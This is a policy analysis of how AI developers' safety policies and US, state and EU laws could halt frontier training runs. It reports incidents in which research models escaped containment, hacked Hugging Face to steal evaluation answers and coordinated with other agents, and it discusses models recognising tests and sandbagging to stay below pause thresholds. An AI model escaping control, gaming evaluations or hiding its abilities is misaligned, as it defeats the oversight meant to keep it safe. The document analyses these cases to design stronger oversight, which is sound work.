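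Making the promise conditional made agreement easier. A company that doubts its models will become dangerous soon can sign without expecting much disruption, because it has to stop training only if they do. The promise also gives it a reason to build safeguards early, since late ones would delay training.

METR introduced the idea of frontier safety policies in 2023, and the first company published one that September. Sixteen companies agreed to publish policies in May 2024, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found twelve published policies, eight of which set conditions for halting development. Amazon, Naver and xAI had conditions for halting a release but not for halting development.

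| Company | Early wording | Later wording | Duty to halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2023: pause training if it gets ahead of the required safeguards | February 2026: delay development if Anthropic is leading the race and sees a significant risk of catastrophe | Loosened |
| OpenAI | 2023: no further development of a model whose risk stays "Critical" after safeguards | April 2025: safeguards required during development at "Critical," but OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without similar ones | Loosened |
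| OpenAI | No fixed time for responding to an alert | August 2026: pause if staff can't rule out a serious alert within 30 minutes | Tightened |
| Google DeepMind | 2024: put development on hold or take other steps to keep models below the threshold | 2025: the response may include a hold | Loosened |
| Meta | February 2025: stop development at the critical threshold if the risk can't be mitigated | December 2025: same commitment | Unchanged |

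Anthropic made the largest change. Its 2024 revision had already allowed temporary safeguards in place of a pause. In 2026 it gave up the promise to pause regardless of what others did, arguing that if careful developers stopped alone, the least careful would set the pace. That argument has some force, but the change removes the commitment in a close race, when pausing would hurt Anthropic most.

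OpenAI's exception for rivals has a similar effect, although the company said it would make any changes cautiously, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI updates safety rules amid AI race*. The April 2025 version of the policy still required OpenAI to halt further development if a model reached Critical, until it had specified safeguards that would meet that standard. By August 2026 the company was rewriting the whole policy, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In November it said it would stop training or delay a release if the evidence of safety fell short of its standard, according to 日本時事新聞.

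OpenAI also has a document for complying with California and EU law, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. It applies mainly to models the company has released and only sometimes to models it uses internally, so it's unlikely to stop a training run.

Google DeepMind's early safety policy already gave the company an alternative to pausing, and the later version made pausing one option in a plan. The policy did expand to cover more dangers, and by late 2025 it had thresholds for misuse, automated AI research and misalignment (models pursuing goals their developers didn't intend).

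Meta's promise to stop is the plainest of the four, but its threshold depends on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. If a rival's model could already enable the same scenario, Meta's might never reach the threshold. A license condition with this wording would weaken each time any company released a dangerous model.

### What a close reading of the policies found

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that most of the twelve policies leave the developer a lot of room to avoid pausing. The researchers scored each policy on 65 weighted criteria covering how the company identifies, analyzes and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility. They supported each of the 780 scores with quotes and reasons.

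*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) adapts practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Under the framework, a developer chooses a measurable sign of danger and a measurable level of protection to match it. For example, once a model solves a certain share of hacking tasks, monitoring must catch a certain share of violations. If the developer can't reach that level of protection, it should pause development or deployment.

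Overall scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. A company that copied the best provision on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so much of the gap comes from provisions that at least one competitor had already adopted.

Stelling and colleagues found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" when discussing pauses, and that it wasn't clear who had the final decision or a veto. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many thresholds relied on words like "severe" without a measurable condition. An outsider can't predict from such a policy when the company would pause, or tell afterward whether it should have.

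The scores need some caution because the benchmark's lead developer works at SaferAI, which did the grading, and someone else might weigh the criteria differently. The grading also covers companies' written policies rather than their actions. Anthropic received its top score before it rewrote its policy in February 2026, and OpenAI later paused training even though its policy left it plenty of discretion.

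### OpenAI's two pauses

In July 2026 an OpenAI research model got past the company's containment during a security evaluation and breached systems at Hugging Face. OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then reviewed each kind of work to decide whether it could safely resume, and the two pauses in training followed.

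| | Announced August 18 | September 20 to October 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The July incident, and early evidence that Astra might be at the Critical level for cybersecurity | A research model gained limited internet access through a configuration error |
| Scope | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release; the largest planned run stayed on hold for longer | Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models |
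| Who decided | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Restart criteria | Stronger research environments and wider monitoring; more evidence of alignment for the largest run | Proof that the gap was closed, and more attempts by testers to break the system |
| What changed | Stricter isolation, more monitoring and the 30-minute rule | No live internet access in frontier training, and a system that halts output within 35 seconds of an order |

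OpenAI judged its own readiness both times. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, published independent reports on the July incident, but neither had any power over the restart.

The 30-minute rule is the part of OpenAI's new arrangements closest to a self-executing condition. When the monitoring system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Anthropic said it had built a similar tool, according to Fortune (2026).

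The September incident was an early test of the rule. Monitoring detected the problem within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it 3 minutes later, but OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop the run. If the rule applied, staff missed its deadline by about two hours. They may have had a good reason, or the alert may not have been in the highest category. A license could require the developer to tell the regulator which.

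The new halt system would have saved little of that time, because the slow step in September came before anyone gave the order. The system works on the infrastructure that runs the models, so researchers don't have to build a stop into each program, and it cuts off frontier research jobs if the control system itself fails. These features are useful, but OpenAI's automatic stop for jobs that reach the internet does more to reduce that delay, because nobody has to make a decision.

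OpenAI stopped the affected run on September 20 and then widened the pause. The run won't restart, and OpenAI planned to begin a new one with more measures to keep the model to its assigned task, according to the Beijing news site 千龙网's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). OpenAI therefore lost some of the training it had already done, as well as the time spent idle. ChatGPT and its other public services kept running, which supports the idea that a regulator could suspend training without cutting off customers.

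OpenAI's criteria for restarting training were better than nothing but fairly loose. According to Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), OpenAI said the pause would last until it had "validated that the gap is resolved" and done more testing. It also said it would resume only when "confident" that it had additional safeguards, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. An engineer can check whether a gap is closed, but the criteria didn't specify how long testing had to last or what result would have kept training stopped.

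The pause ended on October 1. On October 23 OpenAI announced that it had resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. OpenAI said the pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage, and it expects to pause again as new problems emerge.

### Why the runs stopped

The September pause followed an incident. OpenAI had confirmed Astra's Critical rating on September 1 and was still running frontier training on September 20. Reaching the Critical threshold changed the required safeguards but did not keep training stopped.

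The August case is harder to attribute to one cause because OpenAI gave both reasons. The order of events suggests that it acted on the incident first. OpenAI restricted its research models right after the July breach, about a month before it decided that Astra might be Critical. During the week of that decision, its staff told a security conference that they were slowing testing to improve security, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

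Even if the threshold didn't start the August pause, it probably made it longer or broader. OpenAI applied its strictest security requirements to work involving Astra because the model might have Critical abilities, and on August 18 a significant number of Astra jobs were still paused until they met those requirements. An if-then commitment is supposed to work this way, by holding back work on a model until the safeguards are in place. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also wrote that the company had "always said" it would act if capabilities outstripped safety, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

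That summer Anthropic also disclosed three cases in which its models had got out of an outside partner's test environment, after reviewing more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs, according to 千龙网. In response it moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work, froze the setup of some reinforcement learning environments and paused nonessential training. Yet that August it said its most capable models wouldn't require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report.

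It makes sense that incidents stop training more readily than thresholds do. After a breach, nobody inside the company can argue that the danger is hypothetical, and lawyers, customers and politicians are asking questions. A threshold usually rests on test scores that people can dispute. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission likewise acted faster on sleeping operators at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant than on suspected cracks at the Davis-Besse plant.

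Waiting for an incident is a poor policy for the worst dangers, though. Stelling and colleagues point out that aviation and nuclear power improved by learning from accidents, while some harms from AI could be irreversible or global. The incidents of 2026 were mild enough to learn from, and OpenAI called the July breach a "warning shot," but another danger might come without one.

### Anthropic reaches its research threshold

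Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI that speeds up the development of better AI, because models could then improve faster than anyone can test them or build safeguards. The threshold applies if the company observes or expects the speed-up.

In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5, METR used internal data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. METR also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that it understated the acceleration.

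On November 10, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

Anthropic doesn't appear to have paused training in response. Its 2026 policy doesn't require an automatic stop, and mostly determines what the company then has to analyze, report and protect. Under its 2023 promise, Anthropic would have had to check whether the matching safeguards were ready, and stop if they weren't. The safeguards may well have been adequate, but Anthropic made the decision to continue, and the public can't check much of the evidence. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up too.

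The announcement was good practice in one respect. It makes sense for a threshold to cover expected abilities as well as observed ones, because a company that waits to observe a dangerous ability before admitting to it has no time left to prepare.

Unlike a cybersecurity threshold, this threshold concerns the pace of a whole company's research, so stopping one training run might not help much. Finished models could keep designing experiments and writing code for the next run during the pause. A license condition aimed at this danger would have to limit both training and the internal use of models for AI research.

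### What a license would have to add

When a pause is voluntary, the company can decide for itself when it has reached a threshold, whether its safeguards are good enough and when to resume. A legal requirement to pause would have to give those decisions to someone else, or at least fix the answers in advance.

The threshold should be a number on a specified test, such as solving 40 percent of a secret set of hacking tasks. A threshold of "severe risk" wouldn't work, because a company and a regulator could argue for months about whether it had been met while the run continued. The number shouldn't depend on what competitors' models can do. Because incidents have been much more effective than test scores at stopping training, the license should also list incidents that trigger a suspension regardless of the scores. The draft operating limit for monitoring, for example, requires a suspension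 when a model escapes its environment.

The tests have to come at set points in the run. Anthropic's 2023 policy offers a useful design. It called for a test at every fourfold increase in effective compute (compute adjusted for improvements in training methods) and set the warning level about sixfold below the dangerous one. If a model fell just short of the warning level at one test, its effective compute could therefore grow fourfold before the next test and still be below the dangerous level by a factor of about 1.5 (6 ÷ 4).

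That arithmetic suits pretraining better than reinforcement learning, so a license would also need to require tests at fixed intervals, perhaps every two weeks. Those intervals become too long when progress speeds up. If models improve twice as fast, they change as much in four weeks as they used to in eight. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026), METR calculated from OpenAI's records that pretraining loss, a measure of a model's errors in predicting text, had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

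Someone outside the company has to run the tests or at least confirm the results. METR's work at Anthropic shows that a developer can give outsiders internal data and still protect its secrets. But METR could only publish its disagreement. Under a license, the regulator should see everything the evaluator sees, including what the public version leaves out, and the evaluator's finding should suspend the run without a further decision by an official.

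The rule for restarting training matters as much as the trigger for pausing it, because the developer will press hardest for leniency when its chips are idle. OpenAI's September criteria could fairly easily become such a rule. The developer would find and fix the cause, an outside team would attack the repaired system for a set number of days, and training would resume only if the attacks failed. If the trigger was a test score, the developer would have to show its safeguards met the standard for the higher level of ability.

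An outside judge need not make the pause much longer. If OpenAI had needed four days in September to find and fix the fault, and an outside team had then spent seven days attacking the system, the run could have resumed after 11 days, about as long as the actual pause. This assumes the team could start immediately, so the regulator would have to keep one available.

A license would also weaken the companies' best argument for loosening their promises. OpenAI's exception for rivals and Anthropic's condition about leading the race both respond to the fear of stopping alone. A threshold that applied to every American developer would ease that fear. A foreign competitor could still make progress while American companies paused, and Congress might want an exception for that case. The exception should require written approval from a government official, since a developer will nearly always believe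 its rivals are close behind.

### When models recognize the test

All of this depends on tests that measure what a model can really do, and models are getting better at noticing tests. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases.

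An alignment evaluation measures how a model tends to behave, so a model that detects signs of a test may behave better than usual. A capability test is a little less vulnerable because the model would also have to do worse deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. But a model that sandbagged could keep a training run going by scoring below the threshold for a pause, and the developer might welcome the low score.

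A developer can set the threshold with a margin. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model able to solve 50 percent of the hacking tasks (odds of 1) would need safeguards the developer doesn't have. Evaluators expect that a model's odds could grow by a factor of 1.8 between tests, and that a test could understate them by a factor of 1.5. The run should then stop when the measured odds reach 1 ÷ (1.8 × 1.5), or 0.37, which means solving 27 percent of the tasks.

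The margin has to grow if progress speeds up. If models improved twice as fast between tests, their odds could grow by a factor of 1.8 × 1.8, or 3.24, and the threshold would fall to 17 percent. The regulator could instead test twice as often and keep the threshold at 27 percent. Either way, the rule would stop some runs that were never close to danger. Developers would object, with some reason, but they could shrink the margin by giving evaluators better access and more time.

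A margin can compensate for tests that are somewhat wrong, but not for a model that sandbags heavily. If a model could solve 60 percent of the tasks but deliberately solved only 10 percent, the test would understate its odds of solving a task by a factor of 13.5. A margin that large would put the threshold below 7 percent even if the model stopped improving, and would halt nearly every useful run.

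Evaluators therefore need ways to get around sandbagging. Besides training a copy to do its best, as in the three-checkpoint example, they can build tests from real work so that the model is less likely to recognize them as tests. Reading the model's written reasoning for signs of deliberate failure may help, but this reasoning doesn't always reflect a model's actual motives, according to research cited in Fortune (2026). OpenAI's monitoring includes detectors that inspect a model's internal activity. Evaluators might adapt these to look for sandbagging, though they may not catch it reliably.

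This is another reason to include incidents as a trigger. A model can hide an ability by failing a test, but if it uses that ability during training, the monitors may catch it, which would stop the run even if every earlier score had been low.

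## Disclosure laws already in force

When a test suggests that a training run should stop, the developer usually decides whether to stop it. But since January 2026, California has been able to penalize the largest developers under SB 53 for breaking their own published safety policies. New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315, and the part of the EU AI Act that covers the most capable general-purpose models take a similar approach. The four laws mainly require documents, and none requires a license.

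### What the laws require

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Who has the main duties |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Governor signed it in September 2025; in force since January 1, 2026 | Developers with a model above 10^26 FLOP and annual revenue above $500 million |
| RAISE Act | Governor signed it in December 2025; takes effect January 1, 2027 | Same thresholds as California |
| SB 315 | Became law in summer 2026 | The very largest developers |
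| EU AI Act | Duties began August 2, 2025; enforcement powers began August 2, 2026 | Providers of models above 10^25 FLOP, or of smaller ones the EU designates |

Illinois laws passed by the end of May, as SB 315 apparently was, normally take effect the next January unless they set another date.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington research center CSIS, cites outside estimates that only three models had been trained with more than 10^26 FLOP as of May 2026, and about 15 more with over 10^25. The real numbers are probably higher, because developers rarely publish their compute. None of the three is Anthropic's, but Anthropic has published a compliance framework for SB 53.

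Under SB 53, a large developer has to:

- publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and review it every year;
- follow that framework;
- publish a report when it releases a new or substantially modified model;
- send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use;
- report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury;
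- avoid punishing certain employees who report dangers.

A risk counts as catastrophic if it could lead to more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage.

Some of these duties add very little work. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), developers meet the reporting duty for new models if they already put the information in their system cards, the documents that accompany a release. Summaries on internal use are due every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" that the developer specifies, as the law is quoted in *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*.

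New York's law closely follows California's but sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting most incidents. According to CSIS, lawmakers removed whistleblower protections and mandatory outside evaluations from earlier versions. The final law also omits the original bill's ban on releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

Illinois kept a stronger check in SB 315, which KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* identifies as the first of these state laws to require third-party audits. The auditors assess whether developers comply with their own safety policies, according to Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*. They could therefore approve a developer whose policy never requires it to stop training.

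The EU imposes broader duties. Providers of the most capable models have to evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents, and protect them from theft and hacking. A voluntary code of practice explains how a company can comply.

### Publishing a promise and keeping it

SB 53 largely lets developers decide what their frameworks contain. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee says the law sets no particular standards and "simply requires developers to explain whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. The framework must cover how the developer reviews its safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively internally, but it doesn't have to include any condition for starting or continuing a training run.

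The duty to follow the framework could have more effect. A California Legislature analysis of SB 53 lists a developer's failure to comply with its own framework among the violations that carry a penalty. SB 53 can therefore make a voluntary pause commitment legally binding. For example, if Meta put its promise to stop development at a critical threshold into its SB 53 framework, training past that threshold without adequate safeguards would break the law.

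But the developer can change the commitment. After a material change, SB 53 gives it 30 days to publish the new framework and a justification. Suppose a developer commits in its framework to halt training if a model solves 40 percent of a set of hacking tasks. On June 1 the model solves 38 percent, so on June 3 the developer raises the limit to 60 percent. Training continues legally, and the public may not find out until July 3.

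In February 2026, soon after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic publicly loosened its promise to pause, and the law didn't prevent it. A developer can also keep its strongest promises out of its compliance document. OpenAI, for example, puts its rules for dangerous abilities during development in its Preparedness Framework instead.

Developers can also dispute what their promises mean. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for models with a "High" level of cybersecurity ability. OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only if the model could also work autonomously for long periods, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous. A legal duty to keep promises gives companies a reason to make vague ones, and most published policies were already vague.

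### Who checks, and what a violation costs

Under all four laws, the run continues if nobody acts, which answers the third question from the first section. The table covers the other three questions.

| Law | Fact or document? | Who judges? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Mostly documents, plus following the framework | The developer at first, then the state attorney general | $1 million per violation |
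| RAISE Act | Mostly documents, plus following the framework | The developer at first, then state officials | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation |
| SB 315 | Mostly documents, plus following the framework | A third-party auditor, then the state | Civil penalties |
| EU AI Act | Documents, but also actual security and risk reduction | The developer at first, then the European Commission | 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

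New York's bill originally set penalties ten times higher, at up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. CCIA, a technology trade group, objected to that version.

In the inequality p × F + q × L > C, F is tiny under SB 53. Suppose a developer's framework required the three-month testing stop from the first section, at a cost of $300 million. If the developer skipped the stop and a court counted this as one violation, the maximum fine would be $1 million. Even if the court counted each of the 90 days as a separate violation, the fines would total at most $90 million. According to Transformer, Anthropic's revenue had reached a rate of $47 billion a year, or about $1 million every 11 minutes, by the time Illinois's House passed SB 315.

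European fines are large enough to affect a developer's decisions. For a developer with $47 billion in revenue, the maximum fine of 3 percent is $1.41 billion. That developer would accept a delay costing $300 million if it saw more than about a 21 percent chance of the maximum fine for refusing. The fine gives it a reason to delay only if European law requires the delay.

California also has little way of knowing when a developer breaks its promises. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the state will have to rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The group campaigns for stricter rules, but SB 53 does lack an equivalent of the NRC's inspectors at reactors. Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) reports that late amendments narrowed the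 whistleblower protections. That seems unwise, because an engineer who sees a developer ignore its framework may be the state's only source.

### What the EU can order

The code of practice is the closest of these rules to a condition on training. Companies that sign it commit to proceed with development, release or use only if they determine that the model's systemic risks are acceptable. They also have to evaluate the model at points they choose in advance, such as when training compute reaches a set amount. A company that took these commitments seriously might pause a run after a bad result. But each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and decides whether it has met them. Signing is also voluntary, and Meta refused, although the Act's legal duties still apply to it.

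The code originally seemed likely to give outsiders a larger role. CSIS reports that the final version requires outside evaluations but lets a company skip them if it can't find suitable experts or if its model is similar to one already considered safe enough.

The European Commission, the EU's executive body, has stronger powers than any of the three states under these laws. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself. It can then require the company to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability in Europe, or withdraw it from the market. It can fine a company that refuses. Before August 2026, it had to rely on companies' cooperation. For instance, according to Transformer, Commission officials reportedly met Anthropic in the spring to request access to its Mythos model.

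The Commission doesn't appear to have restricted or withdrawn a frontier model yet. By December 2026 it had held its enforcement powers for only four months, and it would normally request information and evaluate a model before withdrawing it, so it's too early to conclude that the Commission is reluctant to act.

Even withdrawing the model from the European market wouldn't directly stop training. The company would lose only its European sales and could keep improving the model in the United States. An order to reduce a risk might affect training more, because the company might have to retrain the model to comply. The Act also has few provisions covering a developer that keeps its best model for internal research and never offers it in Europe.

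Companies have to tell the Commission about a model within two weeks of learning that it has passed, or will pass, the compute threshold. The Commission could hear about a large run before it ends, but the company doesn't have to wait for an answer.

### What SB 1047 would have required before training

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener with conditions that would have applied before training, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. It would have covered models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and more than $100 million of compute to train, and some altered versions of them.

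| Duty in SB 1047 | When it applied | Likely effect on a training run |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable protection against theft and misuse of the model | Before training | A delay, if the developer's security was weak |
| Ability to promptly shut down training and all copies under the developer's control | Before training | New engineering work, and possibly a different setup |
| Written safety and security protocol | Before training | Mostly paperwork, unless it contained firm promises |
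| No release, or use beyond training and evaluation, if the risk of critical harm was unreasonable | After training | Little direct effect on the run, but it could keep staff from using the model |
| Yearly outside audit | From 2026 | Indirect pressure to follow the protocol |

The top two would have been the most likely to constrain developers. A developer can't meet a shutdown duty with a document if its engineers can't reliably stop every copy of a model. OpenAI built its central halt system only in the autumn of 2026, after two containment failures. Under SB 1047, it might have had to build something similar before starting its large runs, although the bill set no time limit for a halt.

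SB 1047 still wasn't a licensing law. Developers could have started a training run without an official's approval, and a court would have decided later whether their security was reasonable. A violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety would have carried a fine of up to 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute, rising to 30 percent for later violations. If the compute cost $1 billion, the maximum fine would have been $100 million for a first violation and $300 million for a later one. The attorney general could also have asked a court to order the developer to stop the violation.

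Newsom objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller models might prove equally dangerous. The concern was reasonable, but the law he signed a year later uses the same compute threshold. Experts told CSIS that even strong supporters of AI safety in Europe would have considered SB 1047 too burdensome at the time.

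The state bills that followed SB 1047 dropped its most controversial provisions. They omitted its liability for developers, according to Carnegie Endowment (2025), and CSIS found no shutdown duty in the newer bills from California, Illinois, Michigan or New York. An earlier version of SB 53, according to the Assembly committee's analysis, would have made developers disclose whether they could shut down a model in an emergency, so a developer without that ability could have complied by saying so.

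### The Hugging Face hack

SB 53's first major test came in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped a security evaluation and hacked Hugging Face to try to steal the evaluation's answers. About 1,200 AI agents found a message board the models were using to communicate, and 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local.

OpenAI apparently didn't have to report any of this under SB 53. Jonathan Snow, an official at the state's Office of Emergency Services, told a hearing on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold." The law's list of critical safety incidents focuses on deaths, injuries and catastrophes. It also covers cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

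The Institute for Law & AI was less sure than Snow, calling it "far from clear" whether the hack would trigger the California, New York or Illinois rules. If lawyers can't tell whether such a serious incident is reportable, companies will have an excuse to stay silent about smaller ones. The public learned the details of the hack from OpenAI and outside investigators. The EU code might have handled it better, since it requires serious cybersecurity breaches to be reported within five days, even if no one is hurt.

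In *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), Wiener said Newsom had made a mistake by choosing the narrower law. SB 1047 would probably have improved reporting, because it gave developers 72 hours to report incidents that raised the risk of critical harm, including some in which a model acted without a user's request. It is less clear whether the bill would have prevented the hack, because its ban on risky uses exempted reasonable evaluations, and the models escaped during an evaluation. A court might have found OpenAI's test environment unreasonably insecure, but probably only after the hack.

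California then turned to older laws. On November 16, 2026, attorney general Rob Bonta sued OpenAI under the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026). Bonta also calls the company a public nuisance and accuses it of deceptive safety promises. The state wants civil penalties, changes to OpenAI's practices, and the profits from the allegedly risky conduct, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Lecher and Boone, 2026). OpenAI told Boone that the suit singled it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since.

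If the state wins, a court order could change how OpenAI trains and tests models far more than a $1 million fine would. But the order would come long after the hack, and a judge would have to work out the technical requirements case by case. Published safety promises may matter more in a suit like this than under SB 53, because prosecutors can compare them with what the company did and argue that it misled the public.

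The suit also suggests that the state had learned little through SB 53, since it would have had less need for subpoenas if it were already getting good incident reports. According to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026), the attorney general accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with blog posts, public information and redacted messages, and of withholding "the full universe of incidents known to the company." These are allegations, and OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office.

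### Have the laws changed what developers do?

SB 53 has produced new documents, such as the compliance frameworks from Anthropic and OpenAI, but its effect on training is harder to find. OpenAI's two pauses in 2026 are the obvious candidates, though the company gave other reasons for them. The law may have made it harder for OpenAI to ignore its own Preparedness Framework, especially if a court would treat that framework as part of the company's legal commitments.

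Developers' attitudes are consistent with a light burden. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed SB 315, and Transformer took this as a sign that they don't expect compliance to be difficult. CSIS found that the bills that became law were modest and mirrored what companies already did. An endorsement doesn't prove that a rule is harmless to a company's plans, because the company might endorse a burdensome rule that hurt its rivals more, but in this case the duties themselves also suggest a light burden.

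OpenAI once opposed SB 53, but after the Hugging Face hack it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The hack seems to have changed its position, rather than the experience of complying with the law.

Beginning January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish yearly summaries of critical safety incidents, and the attorney general must publish yearly summaries of whistleblower reports, according to the law firm ZwillGen. Both summaries will be anonymized and aggregated, so they may show how many incidents occurred but not whether any of them stopped a training run. If incidents like the Hugging Face hack don't count, the first incident summary could be very short.

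### The case for starting with disclosure

The best defense of these laws is that governments don't yet know enough to write good training conditions. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, describe the dilemma: rules adopted too early may lock in ineffective policies, while waiting for evidence could leave the public exposed. SB 53 is supposed to produce that evidence by letting companies choose their own safety practices and making them disclose enough for the government to check. (One of the report's writers now works for the state office that receives the incident reports, another works for Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI.)

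The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the three state laws, likewise calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. That speed is an argument against writing technical limits into a statute, but a weaker one against letting an expert agency set and revise them, as the NRC does with reactor limits.

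Disclosure could help such an agency a great deal. The draft operating limit for monitoring used invented deadlines because there is little operating experience to base them on. If developers had reported 30 incidents like the one at OpenAI in September 2026, including when they detected the problem, reviewed it and halted the run, a regulator could see which step was slowest and set a deadline that good developers had already met. Reports of failed safeguards would also help it decide which equipment to include in a license.

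This defense depends on getting the right reports, and California isn't getting them yet. Ziosi and colleagues want the state to ensure it gets enough information about serious incidents, build its capacity to evaluate models, and prepare for AI that automates its own research. An obvious first change to the law would be to require a report whenever a model escapes its test environment, even if nobody is hurt. Nuclear reactor owners already have to report many shutdowns that harmed nobody.

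Weak laws have so far been followed by stronger measures, although critics might worry that they will satisfy lawmakers and delay further action. Illinois added audits to the approach in California and New York, and in September 2026 Newsom ordered new safety rules that revived parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). In November he proposed emergency shutdown authority, baseline safety standards, mandatory outside oversight and a cap on AI that improves itself, according to Rubio-Licht's *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* (2026). Those proposals would affect training far more directly than SB 53 does, if they become law and Congress doesn't override them. But they were prompted mainly by a hack that SB 53 didn't require anyone to report.

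## Bills that would let the US government stop a training run

None of the state laws lets an official halt a training run in an emergency. By July 23, 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, US House members had introduced two bills that would let federal officials issue emergency orders to AI developers. The FRONTIER Act would give this power to the Secretary of Commerce, and the AI Kill Switch Act to the Department of Homeland Security. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would pause advanced AI development as soon as it became law. Anthropic has also drafted a bill, which leaked in October.

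### What the FRONTIER Act asks of developers

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsors the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists five original cosponsors, including Democrat Lori Trahan. The bill grew out of a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act, according to Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026).

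The text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), applies to models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The duties grow with the size of the company:

- **Frontier developers** have trained such a model or started to. They must publish a report with each new model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
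- **Large frontier developers** have also spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past 36 months and taken in more than $50 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework, pay for a yearly audit, and report regularly on risks from internal use.
- **Very large frontier developers** have spent at least $10 billion and taken in more than $5 billion over the same period. They must also hire an independent verification organization.

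The government would license these verifiers, not the developers. To get a license, a verifier would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and that its methods are adequate. It would have a good reason to be strict, because it would lose the license if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice.

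A verifier with access to unredacted records would report at least every six months. The developer would then have 14 days to describe how it has responded or plans to respond to any recommended fixes, and the verifier would have a week to give its opinion on whether that response is enough. The bill sets fines for failing to hire a verifier, give it access or file the reports, but not for rejecting its advice. Later regulations might require the developer to make the fixes.

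The verifier has to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and a useful model could easily pass this test. Suppose a hypothetical model would bring $500 billion in benefits and has a 1 percent chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, so the model passes, although most people would want the 1 percent chance reduced first.

Verification would also start slowly. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new position, would have 180 days to write the licensing rules. Developers could then wait up to a year after the first suitable verifier got its license, so the verification duty would never begin if no verifier qualified.

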